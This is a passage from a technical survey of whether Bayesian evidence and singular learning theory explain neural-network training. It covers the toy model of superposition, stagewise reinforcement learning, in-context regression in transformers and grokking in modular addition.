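In the unknown-mean example, leaving out the first 50 observations reduces the penalty for the wider prior from 4.48 nats to 0.004. In the wave example, the nine-order model scored 28.9 and the three-order model 11.45 after conditioning on 85 points, which reverses the earlier ranking. Across the 25 image classifiers, the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and the correlation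 improved after Lotfi and colleagues corrected the overconfidence.

Andreas Kirsch of the University of Oxford replied in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. He notes that the conditional marginal likelihood is closely related to cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. He also found that Lotfi and colleagues had mistakenly computed the ordinary validation loss in the deep-network experiments in the first version of their paper. They corrected this in the second version, but validation loss still tracked test performance better than the conditional marginal likelihood did.

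Kirsch also tested the measures on linear regression with 64 inputs and up to 500 training examples, comparing three models with prior standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 100. The full evidence did not identify the best model. The conditional version, which conditioned on half of the available data, identified it only after about 400 examples. He concludes that the full evidence suits a learner that must predict well from the first example, which is rarely how people use a trained network.

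The success of the conditional version therefore gives little support to the Bayesian account of training. Removing the early terms removes most of the prior's influence, and the remaining terms largely measure performance on held-out data.

### Generalization without selection

In more recent work, evidence has been more useful for comparing data sets. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, calculated a bound on test error from P(S), using the Gaussian-process approximation. For ResNet-50, the bound ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and tracked how quickly test error fell with more data on each. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more of the training labels. The path norm, a measure of weight size computed after training, was much less reliable. A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed its trend with label corruption.

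The bound is stable because it does not depend on the optimizer. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it therefore cannot reflect how training affects generalization, including through feature learning. They also kept the architecture fixed and varied the data, whereas Lotfi and colleagues did the reverse. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) compares architectures theoretically by calculating when greater depth relative to width raises the evidence. This would identify which depth suits a Bayesian learner, but SGD might still do better at a different depth.

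Evidence can predict generalization when the prior suits the task and the differences between networks or data sets are large. It is unreliable for closer comparisons, and it did not reflect the benefit of width in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Evidence does not predict which solution SGD selects, because it is a single number for the whole network and does not indicate where training ends. Mingard and colleagues' optimizers had different test errors, but the evidence was the same for all of them.

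## The toy model of superposition

For a solution-by-solution comparison of the posterior with training, we need a network whose solutions we can list. The toy model of superposition comes close. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. When the hidden layer has two dimensions, many of the solutions are regular polygons. Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and the learning coefficient λ of several polygons, then looked for them in posterior samples and SGD runs.

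### Six features in a plane

Their main version has six input features and two hidden units. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases. That makes 18 parameters. Each column Wᵢ is an arrow in the plane that represents feature i. In every training example exactly one feature is active, with a value μ between 0 and 1. If feature i is active, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). It should equal μ for j = i and zero for every other j, and the loss is the mean squared error.

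Two arrows at least 90° apart do not interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs zero. At most four arrows in a plane can all be this far apart. The 4-gon reproduces four features perfectly and does not represent the other two. In the 5-gon, the arrows are 72° apart, have length 1.17 and share a bias of −0.28. A feature at full strength produces 1.09 at its own output, where the target is 1, and 0.14 at each neighbouring output, where the target is 0. The 6-gon represents all six features, but each less accurately.

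A plus sign marks a polygon in which a lost feature has a positive bias of 1/12. This is the feature's average value, since it is active in one example in six and averages 1/2 when active.

| Polygon | Output for the lost features | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | zero for both | 0.111 | about 5.3 (estimate) |
| 4⁺ | zero for one, 1/12 for the other | 0.104 | about 5.8 (estimate) |
| 5 | zero | 0.0687 | 7 |
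| 5⁺ | 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6 | none lost | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

For the last three polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the 6-gon doesn't change the loss, so 17 of its 18 directions count and λ = 8.5. The 5-gon has three more free parameters, because the unused bias can take any negative value and the unused arrow can move as long as it stays short, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In the 5⁺-gon these three parameters are fixed, since the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so λ is again 8.5. At the 4-gons the loss does not have a well-defined second derivative, so Chen and colleagues estimated λ there by sampling.

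### Predicting the transitions

The prediction uses the crossover calculation from the beginning, with one more term. For each polygon, the approximate free energy is

F = nL + λ log n + c

where c is half the squared length of the parameter vector and comes from a standard Gaussian prior. It is 6.38 for the 6-gon and 3.62 for the 5-gon, whose arrows are shorter and fewer. The difference between the two is

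F(6) − F(5) = −0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.75

At 400 examples the difference is +3.5 nats, so the posterior favours the 5-gon by about 34 to 1. The difference reaches zero at 601 examples, and at 1,000 the posterior favours the 6-gon by 7.4 nats. Leaving out the constant would move the crossing to about 445 examples. Near 601 examples, each additional nat in the constant shifts the crossing by roughly 55 examples.

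| Transition | Change in loss | Change in λ | Change in c | Crossing at n of about | Seen in SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺ → 5 | −0.0354 | 2 | 1.62 | 380 | yes |
| 5 → 6 | −0.0206 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 601 | no |
| 5 → 5⁺ | −0.0069 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 1,600 | yes |

Chen and colleagues calculate the first two crossings, and the third follows from their numbers in the same way. The first crossing is uncertain. They use a rise in λ of 2 from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, but their own estimate of 5.8 for the 4⁺-gon gives a rise of about 1.2 and a crossing near 240. That estimate also has a standard deviation of 1.5.

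The 5⁺-gon never has the lowest free energy of the three polygons with known λ. Its free energy drops below the 5-gon's only at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon's has dropped below both.

### The posterior samples

Chen and colleagues checked whether 600 examples are enough for Watanabe's formula to apply by sampling the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, an automatically tuned form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They generated ten data sets of each size and ran six chains on each data set, which gave 3,000 posterior samples per data set. They classified each posterior sample by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases, then inspected clusters of samples to check that they lay near the polygons.

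The most common polygon changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 601. With five input features instead of six, the sampled posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon and never favoured the 4⁺-gon, again as predicted. Below about 400 examples, many samples were far from any known polygon, so they can't reliably test the predicted crossing at 380.

The close match at 601 depends on how the squared error is scaled. The paper's likelihood uses half the squared error, but the losses in its tables use the full amount. Halving those losses would move the predicted crossing to about 1,317. The sampler may have used the full squared error, and if so the prediction holds. Otherwise the match is a coincidence, since explaining it would require the neglected constants to favour the 6-gon by almost 6 nats more than the paper assumes.

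The formula also concentrates the posterior too heavily on the 6-gon. At 1,000 examples it gives the 6-gon odds of about 1,700 to 1 over the 5-gon and 52,000 to 1 over the 5⁺-gon. Those odds imply about two 5-gons and no 5⁺-gons among 3,000 samples, but the run Chen and colleagues inspected contained a visible cluster of 5-gons and a few 5⁺-gons. One possible reason is that the formula used expected losses, which differ by chance from the losses on a particular data set.

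At 4,000 examples the sampler failed. Most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one found the 6-gon from elsewhere. The results therefore depended on the starting points, even though the method was designed to sample this 18-parameter posterior.

### The SGD runs

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and trained on them with SGD for 4,500 epochs, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started each run at a 4-gon plus a little noise, so that it would pass through high-loss critical points early. Fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In those runs, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. On each plateau, the weights matched one of the known critical points.

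A second experiment used more varied starting points. These were 400 samples from the posterior for only 100 examples, and each was trained for 5,000 passes. The loss again plateaued at the values of the known critical points. Many of the plateaus corresponded to variants of the 4-gon in which a large negative bias had switched off one or more corners. Among the polygons in the table, the runs moved along the path 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺.

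The estimated λ rose at every transition, but part of the rise may be an artefact. SGLD samples on a high plateau can drift to lower loss, as they can at the saddles of linear networks, and some estimates on the high plateaus were negative. With hand-tuned step sizes and the chains that drifted away discarded, the estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon. All three are too high, but they correctly place the 5-gon below the other two.

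The clearest transition in the posterior is from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but no run made it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier or a long distance may separate two such regions, or that the step is possible but very unlikely. The network's formula suggests a more specific obstacle. In most of the 5-gon's family of equivalent solutions, the sixth output is zero on every example and the sixth arrow is too short to activate any other output. The gradient for the sixth arrow's two coordinates and the sixth bias is then zero on every example. Batch noise in these three parameters is therefore also zero, and SGD without weight decay cannot change them. The observed step to the 5⁺-gon must have started from weights at which the sixth output was still nonzero on some example. A posterior sampler does not have this obstacle because its random pushes act on every parameter.

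### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues define a transition α → β during training as a run that is near critical point α at one time and near β later, with no other critical point in between. A Bayesian transition from α to β counts even if some third region is the most probable one. If both transitions exist for the same α and β, the Bayesian one is called the antecedent of the other. Their hypothesis reads:

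"The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents."

The claim is that transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts. It does not require every Bayesian transition to have a counterpart in training, so the missing step from 5 to 6 does not contradict it. The paper also states that the two kinds of transition need not be related.

How demanding is the hypothesis? Leaving out the constants, the sample size at the crossing satisfies

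n / log n = (λ_β − λ_α) / (L_α − L_β)

A transition in training lowers the loss, so the denominator is positive and a crossing at large n exists whenever λ rises. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, describes a failure of λ to rise as the only real obstruction at large n. If λ fell along with the loss, β would have the lower free energy at every sample size. In practice, the hypothesis therefore rules out transitions from a complex, inaccurate solution to a simpler, more accurate one, but it does not predict which of several possible transitions a run will make.

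Most of the observed transitions meet this standard. Two transitions between variants of the 4-gon remain inconclusive because their crossings would occur at very small n, where the constants and the errors in λ determine the outcome.

### Shared solutions, order and law

In this model, posterior samples cluster around the polygons and SGD pauses at them, which is good evidence that training and the posterior share critical points. But it is weak evidence that training is Bayesian, because gradient descent slows down near any point where the gradient vanishes, regardless of the posterior.

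The data only partly support a shared order. The runs passed through 4⁺, 5 and 5⁺ in the same order as the corresponding crossings, which occur near 380 and 1,600 examples. Loss fell in steps as complexity rose, as in deep linear networks. However, the most probable region of the posterior changes from 5 to 6, a change that no run made.

If training followed the Bayesian posterior, it would move towards lower free energy. Every run in the first experiment used the same 1,000 examples. On these, the approximate free energy is 113.3 for the 6-gon, 120.7 for the 5-gon and 124.1 for the 5⁺-gon. SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which raised the free energy by 3.4 nats. Moving to the 6-gon would have lowered it by 7.4 nats.

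Treating training time as a growing sample size does not help explain these runs. An SGD run should then move to the 6-gon at an effective sample size of 601, before it could reach the 5⁺-gon at 1,600. Which polygon a run ended at also depended on where it started, whereas the posterior for a given data set is a single distribution. These runs better fit a simpler rule, that SGD moves to a lower-loss critical point it can reach from where it is.

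### Skalse's criticism and the replies

A common objection to singular learning theory is that it describes the posterior and not SGD. Skalse (2023) mentions this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, but does not share it. He thinks gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice, based on the function counts he made with Mingard and colleagues. That similarity does not hold in the toy model, so his reason for setting the objection aside is not valid in general.

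His own criticism is that λ measures the wrong kind of simplicity, because the theory's main theorem leaves the prior and the map from parameters to functions unspecified. His example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters, in which each coefficient is a product of one to five parameters. One can arrange the products so that, given a single data point at (1, 1), the posterior favours x⁴ over the constant function 1, although the constant is the more natural guess.

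Skalse attributes this to a lower λ, which is not quite right. Once the data determine all five coefficients, every such function has λ = 5/2 at its most degenerate parameters. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity still favours x⁴, but by 4 log log n, which is about 9 nats at 10,000 examples. His general point still holds, because λ does differ, and in the wrong direction, in the model by Lau and colleagues that mixes a lookup table with the identity.

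He adds that the theory is about infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization. The puzzle is why networks generalize from comparatively little data.

Proponents conceded much of this in the comments. Murfet distinguished the question of how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all from that of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question, though several points remain open, including how the posterior relates to SGD. The theory does not yet answer the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Another proponent called the polynomial pathological and expected λ to track ordinary simplicity reasonably well in real networks. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that studying the map from parameters to functions,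 as Skalse prefers, could itself count as learning theory for singular models.

Murfet, a proponent of the theory, wrote that it is "not yet a theory of deep learning" and that he probably sees a larger gap between Bayesian learning and SGD than its critic Skalse does. Another commenter sympathetic to the theory argued that many people underestimate this gap.

Murfet says that whether the large-n formula is useful with finite data is an empirical question, and cites the toy model as a case where it worked surprisingly well at small n. That is fair for a model with 18 parameters, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, another forum post, warns that in networks with many parameters the formula's error at finite n may be very large, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters.

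### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, again including Murfet, extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The network with parameters w is now a policy, which gives the probability of each action. The regret G(w), the amount by which the policy's average return falls short of the best possible one, replaces the loss.

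The usual posterior needs a likelihood, which rewards do not supply. Elliott and colleagues use exp(−nGₙ(w)) in its place, multiply it by the prior as before, and estimate the regret from n recorded episodes:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ)

Here g(τᵢ) is the shortfall in episode τᵢ, q_w(τᵢ) is the probability of that episode under the policy being judged, and q_wᵢ(τᵢ) is its probability under the policy that produced it. An episode that is three times as likely under the judged policy as under the policy that produced it therefore counts three times. They prove that a version of Watanabe's formula holds for this posterior, with λ now measuring the geometry of the regret. As n grows, the posterior should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, as in supervised learning.

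They then trained an agent with policy gradients, a form of SGD for rewards, to find cheese in a small grid world. In about a third of the episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The training run they display has three stages:

- The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- It heads for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese where it can.
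- It goes directly to the cheese.

Each time the policy changed, the regret fell and the estimated λ rose, both quickly. The order of the policies also makes sense without Bayesian theory, since moving up and left already earns a reward in many episodes and does not require the agent to use the cheese's position.

The rising λ satisfies the condition for a Bayesian antecedent, as it did in the toy model, but it does not locate a crossing in the posterior. The theory also treats the recorded episodes as independent draws from policies fixed in advance. In real training, each policy depends on the rewards from earlier episodes, so the agent's mistakes affect which data it sees next. Elliott and colleagues present their posterior as an idealization of deep reinforcement learning and call the link between Bayesian transitions and the stages of SGD training in supervised learning conjectural.

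## In-context linear regression in transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For linear regression, researchers can write down two solutions that a transformer might learn, a general one and one specialized to the training data. The two differ in loss and complexity, so free energy predicts which the transformer should learn first. Each training step uses new examples, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps, whereas in the toy model SGD reused the same 1,000 examples.

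### The task and its two solutions

Each sequence has a hidden linear rule t, a list of eight numbers. The sequence contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The loss is the squared error averaged over all predictions.

The researchers draw a fixed set of M training rules from a standard Gaussian and call M the task diversity. Every sequence has new inputs and noise.

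The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the rule as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X and Y hold the inputs and outputs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This formula does not use the training rules, so it works equally well on new ones. The specialized solution is a weighted average of the M training rules:

t̂ = Σ pₘ tₘ, with pₘ ∝ exp(−(squared error of rule m on the pairs so far) / 2σ²)

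Suppose that x is a single number, the training rules are t = 1 and t = −1, and σ² = 0.25. After the pair (1, 0.4), ridge regression estimates t as 0.32 and the specialized solution estimates it as 0.92. After ten such pairs, the estimates are 0.39 and 1.00. More examples therefore make the specialized estimate worse if the hidden rule is a new one, t = 0.4. When the hidden rule is one of the two training rules, the specialized solution usually needs fewer examples than ridge regression to estimate it well.

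No predictor has a lower expected training loss than the specialized solution. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the number of rules, M, grows, because a large set of rules resembles the Gaussian distribution they were drawn from.

### Two uses of "Bayesian"

Both solutions are Bayesian estimates of the hidden rule t from the pairs in the prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed. Ridge regression corresponds to a Gaussian prior over all rules, and the specialized solution corresponds to a prior that gives each of the M training rules a probability of 1/M.

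Free energy concerns the posterior over the weights given all the training sequences, rather than the posterior over regression rules given a single prompt. If the prior over rules is the M training rules, a transformer that performs ridge regression does not make the Bayesian predictions within a prompt. The posterior over weights can still favour that transformer if the solution specialized to the M rules is complex enough. With unlimited data, the posterior over weights should favour the specialized solution, provided that some setting of the weights implements it.

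### The diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used "non-Bayesian" in the sense that concerns prompts. They trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps and measured the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the specialized solution and ridge regression. When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer closely matched the specialized solution and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new rules than the specialized solution, but its training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

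They then increased the number of training sequences without adding rules. This moved the transformer towards the specialized solution when the number of rules was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The transformer also performed better than a version of the specialized solution that replaced each rule with a Gaussian of the best width, so blurred memory of the training rules does not explain the result.

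Raventós and colleagues used a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, to check whether the transformers above the threshold had not trained for long enough. Up to 1,024 rules, the smaller transformer came closest to ridge regression at a step roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, and then moved away. On that trend, four times as many rules should take about twice as long, but with more rules the transformer was still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. However, the learning rate decayed during each run, which may have prevented a late change.

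Weight decay lowered the threshold, and in the small transformer extra capacity raised it. Both effects are consistent with a tradeoff between loss and complexity. The loss landscape also differed on the two sides of the threshold. Transformers trained on many rules lay in the same low-loss basin as one trained on unlimited rules. Large loss barriers separated that basin from transformers trained on fewer than 8,192 rules.

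### A general solution that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed transformers throughout training. Each had two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters. They trained each one with the Adam optimizer for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step, using either a set of M rules, with M from 1 to 32,768, or unlimited rules. Every run started from the same weights, and each set of rules contained all the smaller sets, so the first rule appeared in every run.

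They tracked each transformer's loss on sequences with new rules and how closely its predictions matched each reference solution on training rules. To compare runs, they recorded all 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences from the shared first rule, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They reduced these with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The second direction separated the two reference solutions, although the analysis used no information about them.

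With 16 to 128 training rules, the transformer's loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the transformer specialized. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern "transient ridge".

| Training rules M | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | specialized |
| 64 | 9,200 | specialized |
| 128 | 14,700 | specialized |
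| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | general |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | general |

The first two principal components account for only 27.5% of the variation, and a random walk can also produce turning points in such a plot. The detour towards ridge regression is convincing mainly because the loss on new rules changes direction at the same time.

The transformers' final behaviour changes at far fewer rules than Raventós and colleagues' threshold, but the two numbers measure different things. Carroll and colleagues compare the transformers at the end of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues' threshold is the number of rules at which the effect of extra data reverses. The two groups also used different architectures and noise levels.

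### The free-energy explanation

Carroll and colleagues explain these results with the same crossover calculation as in the toy model, extending to transformers the idea that transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts. As M grows, they expect the loss gap between the two solutions to shrink and the specialized solution's λ to rise:

- With few rules, the specialized solution has lower loss and lower λ, so training should go straight to it.
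- At intermediate M, it has lower loss but higher λ. The general solution should appear first and then give way.
- With many rules, the loss gap is tiny and the specialized solution's λ is high, so the switch should come too late to see.

To test this, they estimated λ for each fully trained transformer by SGLD. As predicted, the estimates for the specialized transformers rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the diversity where the detour began. The loss gap also shrank as expected. Above 32 rules, however, the estimates levelled off, perhaps because those transformers only approximated the specialized solution. For high M, training never produced a specialized transformer to measure.

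The estimates also describe a fairly broad region around each solution. Carroll and colleagues set nβ, the factor that multiplies the loss in the tempered posterior, to 30. Watanabe's choice of β would make nβ about 8 million for the 154 million training sequences. At nβ = 30, an estimate of λ = 30 means the sampled weights have an average loss 1 higher than the solution's, whereas the noise variance is only 0.125. Some of the sampling chains for transformers with few rules had also not settled.

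Estimates of λ during training gave mixed support. For some values of M, λ rose sharply around the time the transformer moved away from ridge regression. For M closer to the threshold, this rise was weak or absent, though a general fall in λ late in training may have hidden it.

The timing is harder to reconcile with a literal Bayesian posterior. Suppose the specialized solution has a λ higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.01 nats per sequence. The posterior would switch to it at about 117,000 sequences, which training reaches in 114 steps. With 64 rules, the actual transformer began to move away from ridge regression only at about step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences. For the posterior to switch there with the same loss gap, the difference in λ would have to be about 5,900.

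Carroll and colleagues propose that "some as-yet-unknown principle" governs training, with loss and λ as leading factors. They do not claim that training follows the posterior, and they use the Bayesian formula only for qualitative predictions.

They also do not explain why the general solution stops fading at high M. Under the Bayesian account, the specialized solution should always win eventually if the network can represent it. Limited capacity is one possible obstacle, and smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds. But 362 rules amount to only 2,896 numbers, so a network with 2.65 million parameters should be able to store them easily, though it might have difficulty computing with them. Other possibilities are that training was too short, that the network had lost its ability to change, or that training does not follow Bayesian rules.

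### Predicting behaviour from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a quantitative model. They treat the transformer's prediction as a mixture of the two solutions. The specialized solution has weight p, and after N training steps

log [p/(1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_spec^β − K_gen^β)

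Here ΔL is the general solution's extra training loss, and K is each solution's complexity. The estimate of K is the smallest file size, in bits, obtained by compressing the solution's computer code together with any data it needs. The specialized solution needs the list of training rules, so its K grows with M.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' derivation, the complexity term represents the total prior probability of the weights that implement a solution. This is the same as P(f) in the Oxford experiments, except that Wurgaft and colleagues let the prior reflect the learning procedure as well as the architecture. They do not measure the complexity term in the network, and it does not grow with log n as Carroll and colleagues' penalty does.

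The model has three fitted parameters. The exponent α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, β adjusts the complexity penalty, and γ scales the evidence. For example, with α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice as much evidence. If adding rules halves ΔL and doubles the complexity penalty, the switch to the specialized solution then comes after 16 times as many steps.

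Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, classification and an urn task, in which the transformer predicts the next ball from those already drawn. They made 72 maps of behaviour across training time and diversity, each from 11 training runs. For each map, they fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of N and M and kept the rest for validation. In linear regression, the mixture explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions. The predicted weight p also had a correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's relative distance, which runs from 0 at the general solution to 1 at the specialized one.

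This match is much closer than qualitative predictions could show, but the 97% makes the model look better than it is. When there are many rules, the two solutions make similar predictions, so even a wrong mixture would explain most of the variance. The correlation is more informative, but because most of each map lies near one solution or the other, it mainly tests whether the model puts the boundary in the right place. Wurgaft and colleagues also left out early training, when neither solution described the transformer. In three of the classification maps, they had to multiply the size of the general solution's code by five to get a good fit.

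They dispute the claim that transformers above the threshold only become more general. In their runs with 256 and 512 rules, relative distance kept rising towards the specialized solution. But this measure can rise while a transformer approaches the general solution. Suppose the two solutions are 0.3 apart, and the transformer's distance from the general solution falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while its distance from the specialized solution falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its relative distance then rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

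The urn task provides better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues extended training with 256 and 512 urns to 2 million and 10 million steps, using a decaying learning rate. Transformers whose general behaviour had looked permanent eventually specialized, though later than the model predicted.

### Could learning speeds explain the same results?

The general solution may come first simply because gradient descent learns it faster. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) proposed this for in-context classification in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. In their model, the network learns to use the context before it memorizes labels, and regularizing the in-context mechanism can later cause memorization to replace it.

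A simple model of competing speeds can produce exactly the same curve over training time as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Let p again be the weight of the specialized solution, and suppose that gradient descent changes it according to

dp/dN = (1 − α) γ N^(−α) ΔL p(1 − p)

The specialized solution gains faster when its loss advantage is larger, and the change slows when either solution dominates. Solving this equation gives

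log [p/(1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL + constant

The constant depends on the starting value of p and takes the place of the complexity penalty. The calculation uses no posterior, so a good fit over training time cannot show that training is Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts more than this one, because it uses compressed file sizes to determine how the constant changes with M. A theory of learning speeds would have to derive that change from the network. Wurgaft and colleagues compared their formula with simplified versions of itself, but not with a formula based on learning speeds.

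*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives the strongest support for an explanation based on learning speeds. Instead of regression, this 2026 paper uses Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The general solution forms in a fixed time, while memorizing the training chains takes longer as their number grows. One perturbation sped up memorization at low diversity but did not affect learning of the general solution at high diversity. Memorization also has a second limit, which resembles a shortage of capacity. With about 256 or more chains, the transformer memorized only some of them, and the paper estimates that with more than about 7,000 it would never leave the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a finite switching time whenever ΔL is positive, so it would need an added capacity limit to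 reproduce this.

Solvable models show that dynamical and Bayesian theories can produce similar behaviour. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), gradient flow alone makes the test loss rise when training diversity is 10 and fall steadily when it is 100. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a Bayesian learner on documents with hidden topics. Above a threshold, the general solution appears first and the specialized one later replaces it, with the general solution lasting longer as diversity grows. The specialized solution's excess loss is half the number of parameters divided by the number of training tokens, the usual λ/n for a regular model.

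The general solution may not be a separate competitor to the specialized one. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives it from the specialized solution by keeping only the mean and covariance of the training rules. A network that learned these statistics before the individual rules would pass through something like ridge regression before specializing. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that strategies don't simply compete. In its classification task, the strategy that eventually wins helps the temporary one emerge.

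Changing the training procedure can help separate these explanations. Raventós and colleagues found that doubling the batch size had almost the same effect as doubling the number of steps. This favours an explanation based on the number of examples, since larger batches do not lengthen the path of gradient flow. But the study also used the largest stable learning rate for each setting, and larger batches may have allowed larger steps.

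However, whether the prediction holds can depend on the learning-rate schedule. In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments, the transformer followed the predicted path towards the specialized solution when the learning rate warmed up to its full value over 500 steps, but not when the warm-up took 5,000 steps. The posterior over weights is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training dynamics.

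## Modular addition and bracket matching: different algorithms with the same training loss

In the regression task, the specialized solution had a lower training loss than the general one. On other tasks, two algorithms fit the training data equally well and differ only on new inputs. The loss terms in their free energies are then equal, so which algorithm has the higher posterior probability depends only on complexity.

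### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b below p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 53, there are 2,809 pairs. Researchers typically train the network on a random subset of the pairs, such as 40%, and test it on the rest. The network soon answers every training pair correctly but does badly on the test pairs. Much later, with training accuracy still at 100%, its test accuracy rises sharply. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalization, known as grokking, in 2022. Modular addition is a standard task for studying grokking, according to Google PAIR, a research group.

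The chain rule for evidence shows why a Bayesian learner should prefer the general solution. A learner that only memorizes cannot predict the next answer, so it gives the correct one a probability of 1/53 and incurs a loss of log 53, or about 4 nats, on each new pair. Over 1,124 training pairs, its free energy reaches about 4,460 nats. Parameters that implement addition predict every pair correctly, so their free energy stays fixed at the negative logarithm of their share of the prior. If this value is 2,000 nats, the posterior switches from memorization to addition at about 500 pairs and favours addition by about 2,460 nats at 1,124 pairs.

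Singular learning theory predicts a preference for the general solution only if that solution has the lower λ. Defining λ for a memorizing network requires treating the training set as the whole distribution, because the network's expected loss over all 2,809 pairs is far from the minimum. The value n is then the number of repeated draws from the same training pairs.

Either way, the network learns the two solutions in the wrong order. The posterior for a fixed training set does not change during training, so if it favours addition at the end of the run, it favoured addition at the start too. Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis excludes transitions like this one, where λ falls and the loss does not rise. At best, free energy predicts which solution the network ends up with after long enough training.

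### The coefficients of the two solutions

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They use λ to rank the solutions and attribute the timing to the dynamics of SGD. Their network has one layer of K hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs.

For the memorizing solution, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, assuming that the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights fit the labels. For the general solution, all the weights can move. Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, but one direction does not count toward λ because rescaling the input weights can cancel a rescaling of the output weights. This gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

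These formulas do not support the ranking that Cullen and colleagues claim. In their main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, so the memorizing solution has λ of at most 27,136 and the general one has λ = 80,896. They note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number replaces K. The general solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units for its λ to fall below the upper limit for memorization, and at most 35 for it to fall below the lower limit. Yet they also found that the estimated λ of trained networks grew in proportion to K, and concluded that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare units. The claimed ranking and this growth in λ can both hold only if the number of effective units increases with the width but stays below about a third of it.

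The larger figure is also impossible for the training loss. The formula counts 161,792 independent directions in which the loss rises, but the training set has only 1,124 pairs with 53 outputs each, so only 59,572 outputs can change.

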